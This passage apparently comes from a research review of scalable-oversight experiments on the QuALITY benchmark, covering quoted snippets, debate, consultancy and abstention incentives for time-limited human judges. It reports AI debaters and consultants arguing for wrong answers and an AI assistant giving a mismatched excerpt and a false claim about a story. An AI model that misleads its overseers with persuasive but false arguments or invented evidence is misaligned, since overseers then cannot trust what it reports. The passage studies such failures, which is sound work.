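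Five votes are also too few to label every question reliably. A question that exactly half of hurried readers can answer is equally likely to be labeled HARD or not. If the questions were spread evenly, from ones that no hurried reader gets right to ones that all of them do, the timed accuracy and the share of HARD questions would be roughly what Pang and colleagues found. In that case, about 22% of the questions would switch category if five new readers of the same skill took the test. The real proportion depends on how many questions about half of hurried readers can answer, which cannot be determined from the published averages.

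Under the same assumption, the original readers would have been right on 20% of the HARD questions and new readers on 29%. This is regression to the mean. Some questions became HARD only because their five readers were unlucky, and new readers would not be unlucky on the same ones. Comparing new judges who were given evidence with the original readers would therefore show a nine-point improvement even if the evidence was useless. Any test of selected evidence on HARD questions needs a control group of new judges who don't see the evidence.

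Pang and colleagues intended the HARD label to identify questions that require an understanding of the whole text. It probably does so only in part, because readers can fail in 45 seconds for other reasons. A slow reader may find the right paragraph and run out of time. If the answer key is wrong, hurried readers who give the true answer count as failures, and the question is likely to be labeled HARD. Questions can also be difficult without a time limit, and the eight-point gap between HARD and EASY for untimed readers suggests that many of the HARD ones are. Careful readers rated HARD questions as needing only slightly more of the text than EASY ones.

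Errors in the other direction are less common. If hurried readers could only guess among four options, at least three of the five would still answer correctly about 10% of the time, and the question would then count as EASY.

The label is still useful. Averaged over hundreds of questions, the HARD half is clearly more difficult for hurried readers, careful readers and language models. But the label is weak evidence about any single question, and it applies to judging with a 45-second limit and four options. A judge with 90 seconds or only two options may find many of the same questions manageable.

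### How current models score

In 2021 the best model answered 55.4% of the whole test set correctly, 38 points below people. That gap has mostly closed. On the official leaderboard, which Pang and colleagues last updated in September 2024, the top system uses GPT-4o and scores 83.1% overall and 77.3% on HARD questions.

Newer results come from studies of retrieval, in which a program picks passages that seem relevant and the model reads only those. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal, 2026) gave models about 2,000 tokens from each text. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (Singh and Weems, 2026) compared retrieved passages with the full text.

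| Who answered | What they read | Questions | All | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote (Pang and colleagues) | Full text | 367 | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (Tian and colleagues) | Retrieved material | 2,523 | 86.2% | – |
| GPT-4o (Jayraj and colleagues) | Retrieved passages | 2,086 | 86.4% | – |
| GPT-4o, first 20 texts only (Jayraj and colleagues) | Retrieved passages | 369 | 93.0% | 89.9% |
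| Language model (Singh and Weems) | Full text | 179 | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| Language model (Singh and Weems) | Retrieved passages | 179 | 81.0% | 79.1% |

GPT-4o's 93.0% is close to the human score, but it comes from 20 texts that were evidently easier than average, since the same system scored 86.4% on the larger set that includes them. The human score also comes from only 20 texts, which Pang and colleagues chose at random. Models are at least close to careful readers, but whether they have caught up is still uncertain, because a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

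These scores depend on the retrieval program as well as the model. GPT-5.5 scored 86.2% with Tian and colleagues' system but only 64.2% with a standard method that combines two kinds of search. It might score higher still with the full text. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 76.7% in Jayraj and colleagues' tests, almost ten points below GPT-4o with the same amount of text.

Some of the models may also have seen the answers during training. Pang and colleagues withheld only the test answers, and all three 2026 studies used other parts of the set. The 64.2% is some reassurance, because a model that had memorized the answers would not need good passages to do well.

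Models also do worse on the HARD questions, though they have no 45-second limit. On the 20 easier texts, GPT-4o-mini answered 77.4% of HARD questions correctly and, by subtraction, about 91% of EASY ones. For GPT-4o, the gap was about five points. Singh and Weems found a smaller difference, but they had just 64 EASY questions.

The set remains useful for experiments on supervision even though models now do well on it, because those experiments depend on the judge having little time rather than on the model being weak. For example, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* uses it for debates in which each debater argues both sides of every question, because some answers are easier to defend whether or not they are true.

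## 2022: Selected snippets under a 90-second limit

Readers given 45 seconds to search a QuALITY story get about half of the questions wrong, largely because the relevant lines are hard to find in that time. Parrish and colleagues tested whether people do better when shown snippets selected by someone who has read the story. Some trials also included short written arguments for each answer. These arguments were the main focus of the experiment, and the trials with snippets alone served as a comparison. The snippets improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

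### Writers with an answer to defend

Parrish and colleagues selected 14 freelance writers from 112 applicants on Upwork to provide the snippets. Each writer read a whole story and then worked through about 14 questions, each cut to two answer options. For every question, the writer defended one assigned option with an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each, and someone else defended the other option. Writers defended right and wrong answers about equally often. Nobody told them which answers were right, although a person who has just read the story can usually tell.

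Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus each time one of five pilot judges chose the answer they argued for. The bonus was 10 cents for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. If judges are right 71% of the time, a writer earns an average total bonus of 36 cents for defending a right answer and 73 cents for defending a wrong one, so writers had good reason to work hard on the wrong answers.

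They chose 2.4 snippets per answer on average, so a judge saw about five snippets for each question. At maximum length, these would total 1,200 characters, or roughly 4% of a typical story.

### What the judges saw

The 194 judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had scored above 90% on a test with very short passages. When they started the 90-second timer, what appeared depended on the condition:

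- **P (passage):** the story alone.
- **PS (passage and snippets):** the story and the snippets for both answers.
- **PSA (passage, snippets and arguments):** the story, the snippets and both writers' arguments.

Judges could read the story in all three conditions, so those with snippets had everything the other judges had. They could also click a snippet to read the lines around it and check whether the writer had quoted it out of context. A question still unanswered after the 30 extra seconds counted as wrong.

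Three workers judged each question in each condition. Workers rotated through the conditions in random order and never saw the same question twice, so differences between conditions are unlikely to be due to one condition having better judges. About one trial in ten was a catch trial with an easy answer. In PS and PSA, for example, the wrong option came with material from a different question. The median worker got 88.9% of the catch trials right, which suggests that most workers were making an effort.

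### Accuracy with and without snippets

Parrish and colleagues' main chart shows how many questions none, one, two or all three of the workers got right in each condition, but they do not give average accuracies. PS was the best condition and P the worst, whether one counts questions that all three workers got right or that at least two did.

They give percentages only broken down by whether most hurried readers, most careful readers or both had found the wrong option tempting in the original QuALITY tests.

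| Who had found the wrong option tempting | P | PS | PSA | Gain from snippets (PS − P) | Share of the gap closed, if untimed readers score 89.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 5.3 points | 25% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | 3.8 points | 20% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | 9.8 points | 37% |

About half of the questions belong to the top row. The paper does not report how the rest divide between the other two rows, but any split gives an average accuracy of 65 to 69% for P, 73 to 74% for PS and 70 to 71% for PSA. The snippets therefore raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 or 3.

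The released data cover 1,472 questions, with three judgments per question in each condition. If the judgments were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about one percentage point. They are not quite independent, because each worker answered many questions, but the gain from snippets is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The loss from arguments is less certain, and Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

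The last column of the table is approximate because it uses Pang and colleagues' figure of 89.1% for untimed readers on QuALITY-HARD, where questions have four options. Untimed readers would probably score higher with two options, since they could no longer choose either of the wrong answers that Parrish and colleagues removed. If they got everything right, the shares would drop to 17%, 13% and 26%, but with either figure the snippets closed less than half of the gap. Using the HARD figure is reasonable for the top two rows, because a question is HARD by definition if three of five hurried readers chose the same wrong option, but the bottom row may also contain EASY questions.

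The experiment also does not show how much 90 seconds with the story helped by itself, because no judge answered without the story. Judges who saw only the question scored about 60% in Khan and colleagues' study, which used a different selection of QuALITY questions. If the judges here would have scored the same, 90 seconds of unaided searching added only 5 to 9 points, about as much as the snippets added on top of that.

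### Which wrong answers were hardest to reject

Judges in the P condition did best when the wrong option had fooled only hurried readers (70.2%) and worst when only careful readers had found it tempting (62.5%). One would expect them to do worst when the option had already fooled hurried readers, and Parrish and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the result.

Part of the reason may be that five votes are a weak test of whether an option is tempting. If hurried readers guessed at random among four options, some wrong option would get at least three of the five votes 31% of the time. Some of the options that fooled hurried readers therefore probably got their votes by chance. This does not explain why the careful readers' choices worked so well, since those also rest on a few votes. Perhaps the story gives some real support to an option that tempts people who know all of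 it, and a judge who finds the relevant lines may still be unsure.

With snippets, accuracy was nearly the same in all three rows, between 72.3% and 74.0%. The gain was largest in the bottom row because judges without snippets did badly there. If the two lower rows each contain a quarter of the questions, each row's gain has a standard error of about two points. The difference between their gains, 9.8 and 3.8 points, is then a little over twice its standard error, so it is suggestive at best.

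The arguments also reduced accuracy most in the bottom row, from 72.3% to 67.7%. Accuracy in that row was 3.5 to 4.0 points below the others in PSA, compared with only 1.0 to 1.7 points in PS. Parrish and colleagues doubt that writers could defend these wrong options more convincingly, because accuracy was lower in this row in every condition and the gap was no bigger in PSA. The gap was indeed no bigger than in P, but PS is the better comparison because PSA judges also had the snippets. A plausible wrong answer may well be easier for a skilled writer to defend, although a difference this small could also be chance.

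### How long judges took

Most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 seconds with snippets and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Snippets made judges faster as well as more accurate, presumably because they spent less time searching. The times start when the story appears, so they exclude reading the question, which had no time limit. They also exclude the writers' work, so they don't measure the net saving.

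The arguments added only three seconds to the median. Two arguments of the maximum length contain about 180 words, which take about 44 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Unless the arguments were much shorter, many judges must have skimmed or skipped them, or read them instead of looking at the story.

A pilot with a separate group of 55 judges suggests that the arguments did not fail merely for lack of reading time, though some judges complained that they had no time to read them. Parrish and colleagues began with a 60-second limit, then raised it to 90 seconds for half of the questions in the next round. In the last round, half of the questions had a 90-second limit and half had 120 seconds. Accuracy improved very slightly from 60 to 90 seconds and tended to be slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Where longer limits did help, they helped most when judges had the story alone. If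 the arguments had only needed more reading time, PSA should have benefited most.

This is fair evidence against the time explanation, but the way judges were paid weakens it.

Workers received 15 cents per trial plus 40 cents for a correct answer, which Parrish and colleagues expected to average about $16.40 an hour. At that rate, raising accuracy by ten percentage points earns a worker an extra 4 cents per trial on average, the same as about nine seconds of work. Workers trying to maximize their earnings therefore had little reason to use a longer limit, so the pilot is better evidence of how such workers use extra time than of how much extra time can help.

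For the main group, Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between a worker's average time and average accuracy. This compares different people, so it can't show whether a given person would do better by taking longer. A slow worker may be careful or may just read slowly. Parrish and colleagues think some people are better at working out which words to search for, which would make them both quick and accurate.

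### The pull of extra snippets and longer arguments

Each additional snippet that came with an answer raised how often judges chose it by 2.8 points in PS and 4.2 points in PSA, compared with judges who had the story alone. An answer with three snippets therefore had an estimated advantage over one with a single snippet of 5.6 points in PS and 8.4 in PSA, about as large as the whole improvement in accuracy.

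This isn't necessarily a mistake by the judges, since a right answer may have more support in the story, giving its writer more to quote. But Parrish and colleagues do not report the effect separately for right and wrong answers, so quantity alone may explain some of it. Giving both answers the same number of snippets would remove the problem.

Longer arguments also did better, with every ten additional words raising an answer's share by about 1.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so the judges were responding to a feature that did not indicate which answer was correct.

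After the experiment, 91 workers who had done at least ten trials in each condition answered a survey about their methods. Those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate in PS and PSA than those who said they didn't. This doesn't prove that reading the snippets improved their accuracy, because conscientious workers may be more likely to read snippets and also more accurate for other reasons. The comparison between conditions is better evidence because the same workers took part in every condition.

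Of the 91 workers, 51 said they used the arguments, and 21 said they ignored them from the start or gave up on them after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fit neither group. In PSA, accuracy did not differ significantly between workers who read the arguments and workers who ignored them.

### Why snippets helped and arguments did not

A judge can check a snippet much more easily than an argument. The snippet is certainly in the story, and one click shows the text around it. An argument can contain claims about the whole story, and 90 seconds is rarely enough to verify them.

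In the question about Si Pond's humility, the writer defending the wrong answer argued that Si doesn't care for status symbols such as gold watches and wants only enough money for life's necessities. The snippets support this well; in one, he would have preferred a more tangible reward than the watch. But the answer option is about his quaint behaviour at the banquet, which neither the argument nor the snippets describe. A judge who compares the snippets with the option can notice this gap, but one who follows the argument may miss it, because the argument makes a good case that Si is humble, which the question already assumes.

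The argument for the right answer also includes a claim that goes beyond its evidence, namely that Si seems to play down his accomplishments when a woman in the bar recognises him. In the snippets, he is disconcerted when she notices his space pin and gratified when she is impressed to meet him. The interpretation may be fair, but a judge would have to read more of the scene to confirm it.

Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with a judge model that could not see the story. They let the advisers use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers explain that free text makes it easier to lie for a wrong answer. This result makes it less likely that arguments failed in the 2022 experiment only because workers were hurried or poorly motivated, but it does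 not show that people and language models are misled in the same way.

Another explanation, suggested by Parrish and colleagues, is that workers who had fallen for a convincing but false argument may have begun to doubt their own intuitions and rely only on the quoted text. This mistrust would explain why good arguments didn't help, since a judge who ignores bad arguments usually ignores good ones too. It doesn't explain why accuracy fell, because a judge who ignored the arguments completely would be in the same position as one in the PS condition. There is also little support for it in the survey, where mistrustful workers did about as well as the others.

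The two writers also worked independently, so neither had to answer the other's claims. Parrish and colleagues thought that arguments might need rebuttals to be useful. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), and found no improvement from counter-arguments.

Michael and colleagues, whose own debates did help judges, point to other features of the design. The judges couldn't ask the writers questions, and the writers never had to defend their arguments, so they had less reason to avoid false claims. Michael and colleagues also suspect that judges may have paid little attention to the writers' material because they could learn more by skimming the story. That may be true of the arguments, but it is harder to believe of the snippets, because judges who had them were faster and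 more accurate than judges who could only skim.

The experiment cannot show how the snippets helped. Judges may have learned what they needed from the quoted words, or they may have used the snippets mainly as links to the right part of the story. Separating the two explanations would take a condition with snippets that cannot be clicked, or one with a list of links and no quotations. If the snippets helped mainly as links, the benefit should shrink when judges cannot open the story.

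Judges with snippets still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Some QuALITY questions ask about a mood, motive or attitude that the author never states. A careful reader may form the right impression from dozens of small details without being able to say which ones mattered. A writer who can quote only three short passages has to leave out most of those details, and the opposing writer can usually find a few lines that support a different answer.

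## 2022: Five minutes, counter-arguments and the option to abstain

The written arguments in the 90-second experiment may have failed to help judges because they had too little time to check them, or because the two writers never replied to each other. In their October 2022 follow-up, Parrish and colleagues addressed both possibilities by giving judges five minutes and hiring new writers to write counter-arguments to the original arguments. Judges could also abstain, which gives some idea of whether people know when they are likely to be wrong. The arguments still did not improve accuracy.

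### Attacking an argument

The questions, arguments and snippets came from the first experiment. For each question, a new writer read the two existing arguments and wrote a reply to one of them, with extra snippets if they wanted. Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus of 20 cents for each pilot judge who chose the answer they defended if it was right, or 75 cents for each who chose it or abstained if it was wrong. Writers defending a wrong answer therefore only had to create enough doubt to make a judge abstain.

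In one story, a group of humans is trapped on an alien ship, and the question is about the ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. Both original writers quote the same line, in which the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer claims these masters are probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters want their captives unharmed.

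The reply to this argument is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it quotes the machine's explanation that its alien masters only want to question and examine the humans. This is a good rebuttal, but its first point was already in the original argument for the right answer, and a judge could confirm that point in a few seconds by searching for "bounty". The reply on the other side is that the argument for the right answer leaves out the masters' bad intentions, since the ship was a trap. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the masters are bounty hunters.

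Bad writing probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers rated the material from four stories and gave the counter-arguments an average of 7.9 out of 10 for right answers and 7.1 for wrong ones. They also found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments on each side clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

### A pilot that hid the story

Parrish and colleagues hired 32 judges on Upwork from 144 applicants, with a preference for teachers, writers and lawyers. In the pilot, each judge made three decisions about a question:

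1. The judge read the snippets, with or without the arguments, and decided without seeing the story. There was no time limit.
2. The judge saw the material from the counter-arguments and decided again, still without the story.
3. The story appeared for up to five minutes, and the judge made a final decision.

Parrish and colleagues kept the 16 judges who did best on the final decision. These judges' median times were 73 seconds for the first decision, 56 for the second and 117 for the third. A quarter of their first decisions took more than 101 seconds, and a quarter of their third decisions took more than 195. Those two times add up to 296 seconds, which is roughly how the researchers arrived at a limit of five minutes per judgment for the main test. A judge who was slow to read the arguments would still have time to look at the story.

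Even in the pilot, judges typically used only 117 seconds of their five minutes with the story. At 250 words a minute, that is enough to read about 490 words, or a tenth of a 5,000-word story. They may have been sure of their answer by then or just wanted to move on.

The pilot could have shown whether snippets help mainly through their words or as links to the story. The first two decisions are an evidence-only condition, and the third shows what the same judge decides once the story is available. But the paper gives only the times for these decisions and no accuracy for those made without the story. (A fair comparison would need all 32 judges. The best 16 qualified by their third decisions, so their scores on those would be partly good luck.)

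### When it pays to abstain

In the main test, the 16 selected judges answered on a seven-position slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three on either side meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in that side's answer. Judges had the story and the snippets, with or without the arguments, and up to five minutes to decide. They then saw the counter-argument material and had up to five more minutes to decide again. No judge had the story alone, because the first experiment had shown that snippets help.

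The bonus for each judgment depended on the slider. Parrish and colleagues began with a "simple" payment scheme and later switched to one that encouraged judges to abstain more often.

| Slider position | Simple, if right | Simple, if wrong | Encouraging, if right | Encouraging, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely confident | +$0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.45 | −$0.55 |
| Moderately confident | +$0.45 | −$0.30 | +$0.40 | −$0.33 |
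| Slightly confident | +$0.30 | −$0.05 | +$0.35 | −$0.17 |
| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.15 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

Suppose a judge is right with probability p. Under the simple scheme, a slightly confident answer earns an average of 0.30p − 0.05(1 − p), or 0.35p − 0.05 dollars. This is more than the $0.15 for abstaining only if p is above 0.20/0.35, or 57%. Under the encouraging scheme, the average is 0.52p − 0.17 dollars, which is more than the $0.20 for abstaining only if p is above 0.37/0.52, or 71%. Parrish and colleagues give these thresholds as 60% and 75% because they compared the payments in steps of five percentage points.

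In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) propose a stricter way to discourage guessing. A right answer multiplies a worker's payment by 1/T, a wrong one reduces it to zero, and skipping the question leaves it unchanged. If the worker has probability p of being right, answering multiplies the payment by p/T on average, so it pays only if p is greater than the chosen threshold T. In their trials on Amazon Mechanical Turk, error rates fell significantly at the same cost or less. One mistake can cost a worker the earnings from every other question, whereas a judge in the follow-up lost at most 60 cents.

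Parrish and colleagues changed their payment scheme because judges were more confident than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive or thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. So when the researchers introduced the new payments, they also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often. Any difference between the schemes could therefore be due to these messages or the judges' growing experience rather than the money.

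### What the judges decided

The last column of the table leaves out abstentions and gives the share of the remaining answers that were right.

| Payment | Judgment | Material | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | First | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Simple | First | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Simple | Second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
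| Simple | Second | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Encouraging | First | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Encouraging | First | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Encouraging | Second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Encouraging | Second | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Judges who saw arguments were about three points less accurate than judges who saw only snippets under the simple scheme, and about equally accurate under the encouraging scheme.

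The counter-arguments had no visible benefit either. Under the simple scheme, accuracy hardly changed between the first and second judgments. Under the encouraging scheme, right answers rose by 4.1 points when judges saw arguments and by 3.4 points when they saw only snippets. Wrong answers stayed level in the condition with arguments. The increase therefore more likely came from a second look at the story, or from the extra snippets, than from the rebuttals.

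Encouraging judges to abstain made them answer less often but did not make their answers much more reliable. With snippets alone, the share of first judgments in which they abstained rose by 15 points, but accuracy on the rest increased by less than one point. The share of right answers fell by 11.5 points and that of wrong answers by 3.4. If the questions were equally difficult under both schemes, about 77% of the forgone answers would have been right. Answering earns more than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 71%, so these judges would have earned more by abstaining less.

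Judges who also had arguments seem to have abstained more sensibly, since only 63% of the answers they withheld would have been right. A judge who knew exactly how reliable each answer was would withhold those with a 57 to 71% chance of being right, and 63% is in the middle of that range. Seeing a good case for both sides may make people notice that they are unsure, but this is speculative, because the two schemes applied in different rounds and the difference may be chance.

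Parrish and colleagues also report that, under the simple scheme, arguments made judges confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often. This is less serious than it sounds, because the scheme rewards complete confidence as soon as a judge is more than 67% sure. A judge trying to earn the most could therefore report being "completely confident" in an answer that has almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

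### What so few judges could have detected

The researchers tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the same judges' results across conditions. Excluding abstentions, accuracy did not depend significantly on the arguments, on whether it was the first or second judgment, on the payment scheme, or on any combination of these. The payment scheme did significantly affect where judges put the slider. The statistics for that result imply that the analysis used data from only 13 of the 16 selected judges.

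An experiment of this size can easily miss a modest effect. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that an experiment needs 52 people, each taking part in both conditions, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. By the same calculation, 13 people are enough to detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much the effect of the arguments varies between judges.

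The equivalent in percentage points depends on how many questions each judge answered, which the paper doesn't report. If each judge answered 100 questions in each condition with 80% accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. It would miss a true difference of 3.3 points, the gap in first judgments under the simple scheme, about half the time. Real differences between judges would make effects even harder to detect.

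Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that the most typical design for human rating studies in language research is too weak to detect small differences between models. Brysbaert also warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. He estimates that a design like this one would need about 215 people to show that an effect is negligible, though fewer may be enough if each person answers many questions.

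The results are still fairly good evidence against a large benefit. With the same invented numbers, a 95% confidence interval for the 3.3-point gap would run from almost no effect to a loss of nearly 7 points. It is therefore safer to conclude that arguments don't help much than that they do harm. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may be harmful when little is at stake and harmless when mistakes are costly, but they found that the effect of arguments did not differ significantly between the two payment schemes.

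### Why the effect of the extra time is unknown

Judges with snippets were right 74.8% of the time in this experiment and about 73% of the time in the 90-second experiment. Too much else had changed between the two experiments to treat this difference of less than two points as the effect of the extra three and a half minutes.

Judges in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment had to choose an answer, but the 74.8% comes from judges who could abstain, and it counts every abstention as a failure. If the judges who abstained had flipped a coin, the figure would be about 79%. Leaving out the abstentions gives 81%. The apparent benefit of the longer limit is therefore 2 to 8 points, depending on how abstentions are counted.

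The judges and their pay also differed. The online workers in the first experiment faced no penalty for a wrong answer. The follow-up used the best half of a group the researchers had already picked for their writing and work experience, and these judges lost money when they were wrong. Even with only 90 seconds, they might well have beaten the online workers.

The follow-up had no trials in which judges saw the story without snippets, so it cannot show whether selected evidence remains useful when judges have more time. Five minutes is enough to read about 1,250 words or try many searches, so judges might find most of the useful lines themselves, and the snippets would then add less than they did at 90 seconds. An experiment to isolate the effect of time would need trials without snippets and would also have to assign the same judges at random to 90 seconds or five minutes.

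Some of the questions the researchers examined were also open to interpretation, and more time and rebuttals may be of little use for those. The researchers remained optimistic about debate in other settings. When Michael and colleagues later hid the story from judges altogether, debate between people did significantly better than consultancy (p = 0.04).

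## 2020 to 2026: Judging with the story hidden or with an AI assistant

In both of Parrish and colleagues' main tests, judges could open the story while they read the evidence. Other researchers have hidden the story, or left it open and given the judge an AI assistant that has the whole text. Judges in these experiments depended much more on what someone else chose to show them, and they did much better with help than without it. Debate also beat consultancy, which mostly doesn't contradict the 2022 results because the comparisons are different.

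### One step of an argument at a time

Ought, a research organisation, tried an extreme version of this in 2020. Its researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews, using quotations from the reviews as evidence, and split each argument into steps. Each participant judged whether one step was valid, without seeing the review or any other step. If this worked well, people could check an argument about a text of any length, because nobody would have to read more than a few lines.

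The method worked only some of the time. Participants caught some false claims because the supporting arguments contained an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought's researchers considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Such disagreement causes more errors in longer arguments. For example, if participants accept a valid step 90% of the time, a valid five-step argument passes every check only 59% of the time.

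### Five minutes with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues let judges read the story but gave them only five minutes per question. Five people from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, chose among all four options for each QuALITY question. They answered 100 questions with the help of a language model that had the whole story in its input, then a different 100 without the model. They could ask the model for anything, such as a summary, a quotation or the best argument for each option.

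Without the assistant, participants were right 48.6% of the time, and with it they were right 76.8% of the time. Using Pang and colleagues' 93.5% for untimed readers as the ceiling, the assistant closed 63% of the gap:

(76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9 = 63%

This compares individuals with a majority vote. When Bowman and colleagues combined their participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy was 50.0% without the assistant and 86.0% with it, so the assistant closed 83% of the gap.

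On its own, the assistant scored 59.2% when it answered directly and 66.9% when it first wrote 20 attempts at reasoning and answered from the best-rated one. A participant who copied the second set of answers without checking them would have got about two-thirds of the 28-point improvement. The remaining ten points brought the score to 76.8%, which neither the people nor the model reached alone.

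Participants' notes suggest that they got those points by using the assistant to find passages. One wrote that the most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then ask for a quotation containing the answer. Participants could then search the story for the quotation to check that it was real. Even a paraphrase helped if it mentioned an unusual term they could search for, such as "radium gun". Judges in the 90-second experiment could use clickable snippets in much the same way. But participants here also saw the assistant's opinions, so this experiment can't show how much quotations alone would have helped.

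One conversation shows why checking was necessary. The question is about what was bad, apart from the expense, about the night a character called Dennis spent in the Jovian Chamber. In two of the options, he missed a call to help catch a space pirate. One of these adds that a Martian mugged him, and the other that his employer disciplined him and he lost his girlfriend. When the participant asked for the relevant excerpt, the assistant replied that the night had allowed the pirate to escape, but the excerpt it gave describes Dennis brooding over a letter from a woman called Marla while a dancer performs, and doesn't mention a pirate. When the participant asked whether Dennis ever gets mugged, the assistant answered yes and then described his revenge on the pirate.

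The results come from only four of the five participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth, who scored 89% without help, because the experiment requires judges who can't do the task alone. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it may make the assistant look more useful to people in general than it is. With the fifth participant included, unaided accuracy would have been about 57%.

Surprisingly, the other four did no better in five minutes than Pang and colleagues' readers did in 45 seconds (48.2%). This suggests that people who are not fast readers may gain little from extra time unless they know where to look. It isn't proof, because the two figures come from different sets of questions and only Pang and colleagues paid a bonus for right answers.

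### Debate and consultancy without the story

Michael and colleagues never let the judge open the story. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and two options and gave a probability for each.
2. Both debaters wrote an opening statement of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation.
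3. The judge gave new probabilities, with comments or questions if they wished, and either stopped or asked for another round.
4. In later rounds, the debaters replied one after the other, and the judge decided again whether to stop.

Consultants argued for an answer chosen at random and had as much space as two debaters together.

The judges had no time limit, but each extra round reduced their score:

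score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds. Before the penalty, a judge scores −0.15 for giving the right answer a probability of 90%, −1 for 50%, and −3.3 for 10%, so confident mistakes lower the score a lot. An extra round lowers it much less, by about the difference in expected score between being 80% and 82% sure.

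Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, mostly GPT-4-Turbo, to control the debaters' skill and have copies of the same model argue against each other. In the main test, the model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a program kept the one that a judge model without the story rated most persuasive. Perez and colleagues' evidence agents choose sentences in a similar way. Debates lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words in total. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

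| | Bowman and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Five minutes | None | None |
| Limit on the help | Five minutes | Score penalty for extra rounds | Three rounds, 900 words |
| Who chose the quotations | AI assistant, on request | Human debaters or consultants | AI debaters or consultants |
| Who checked the quotations | The judge | The debate website | A matching program |
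| Number of judges | 4 | 19 | 21 |
| Answer options | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy without help | 48.6% | About 50% (from judges' first estimates) | 60% |
| Accuracy with an assistant or consultant | 76.8% | 74% | 78% |
| Accuracy with debate | – | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy with the full text | 93.5% | 92.5% (estimate) | At least 89% |

In the human debates, corrected retention is (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80%, compared with 56% for consultancy. The 92.5% ceiling is an estimate based on debaters' ratings of whether the official answer was right, and the 50% floor assumes that judges who felt unsure would have done no better than chance. If they would have scored 60%, like Khan and colleagues' judges, corrected retention falls to 74% for debate and 43% for consultancy.

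That 60% is uncertain because Khan and colleagues measured it in a separate trial with only 24 questions. Its standard error is about 2 points if the 480 judgments were independent, but up to 10 points if judges mostly agreed with each other on each question. The advantage of debate over consultancy is more certain because it doesn't depend on the floor or the ceiling. It was significant in both studies, although Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, so their two groups are not perfectly comparable.

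Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were also better at recognising when they might be wrong than judges in Parrish and colleagues' follow-up, where encouraging judges to abstain barely improved the accuracy of the remaining answers. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, keeping just the answers given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Discarding the rest is sensible if mistakes would do serious harm, but these figures imply that about 77% of the discarded answers were right.

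### How a program checks a quotation

A judge who can't open the story needs some assurance that the quotations are real. Otherwise a debater with a wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right. Michael and colleagues' website highlighted certified quotations in yellow and listed them in the order in which they appear in the story. Khan and colleagues give more detail about their check:

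1. The debater puts markers around each quotation.
2. A program removes the punctuation from the quotation and the story and changes both to lower case.
3. The program searches the story for the whole quotation as an unbroken string of text.
4. If it finds a match, it labels the quotation as verified. If not, it labels it as unverified.
5. The judge sees the labels, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

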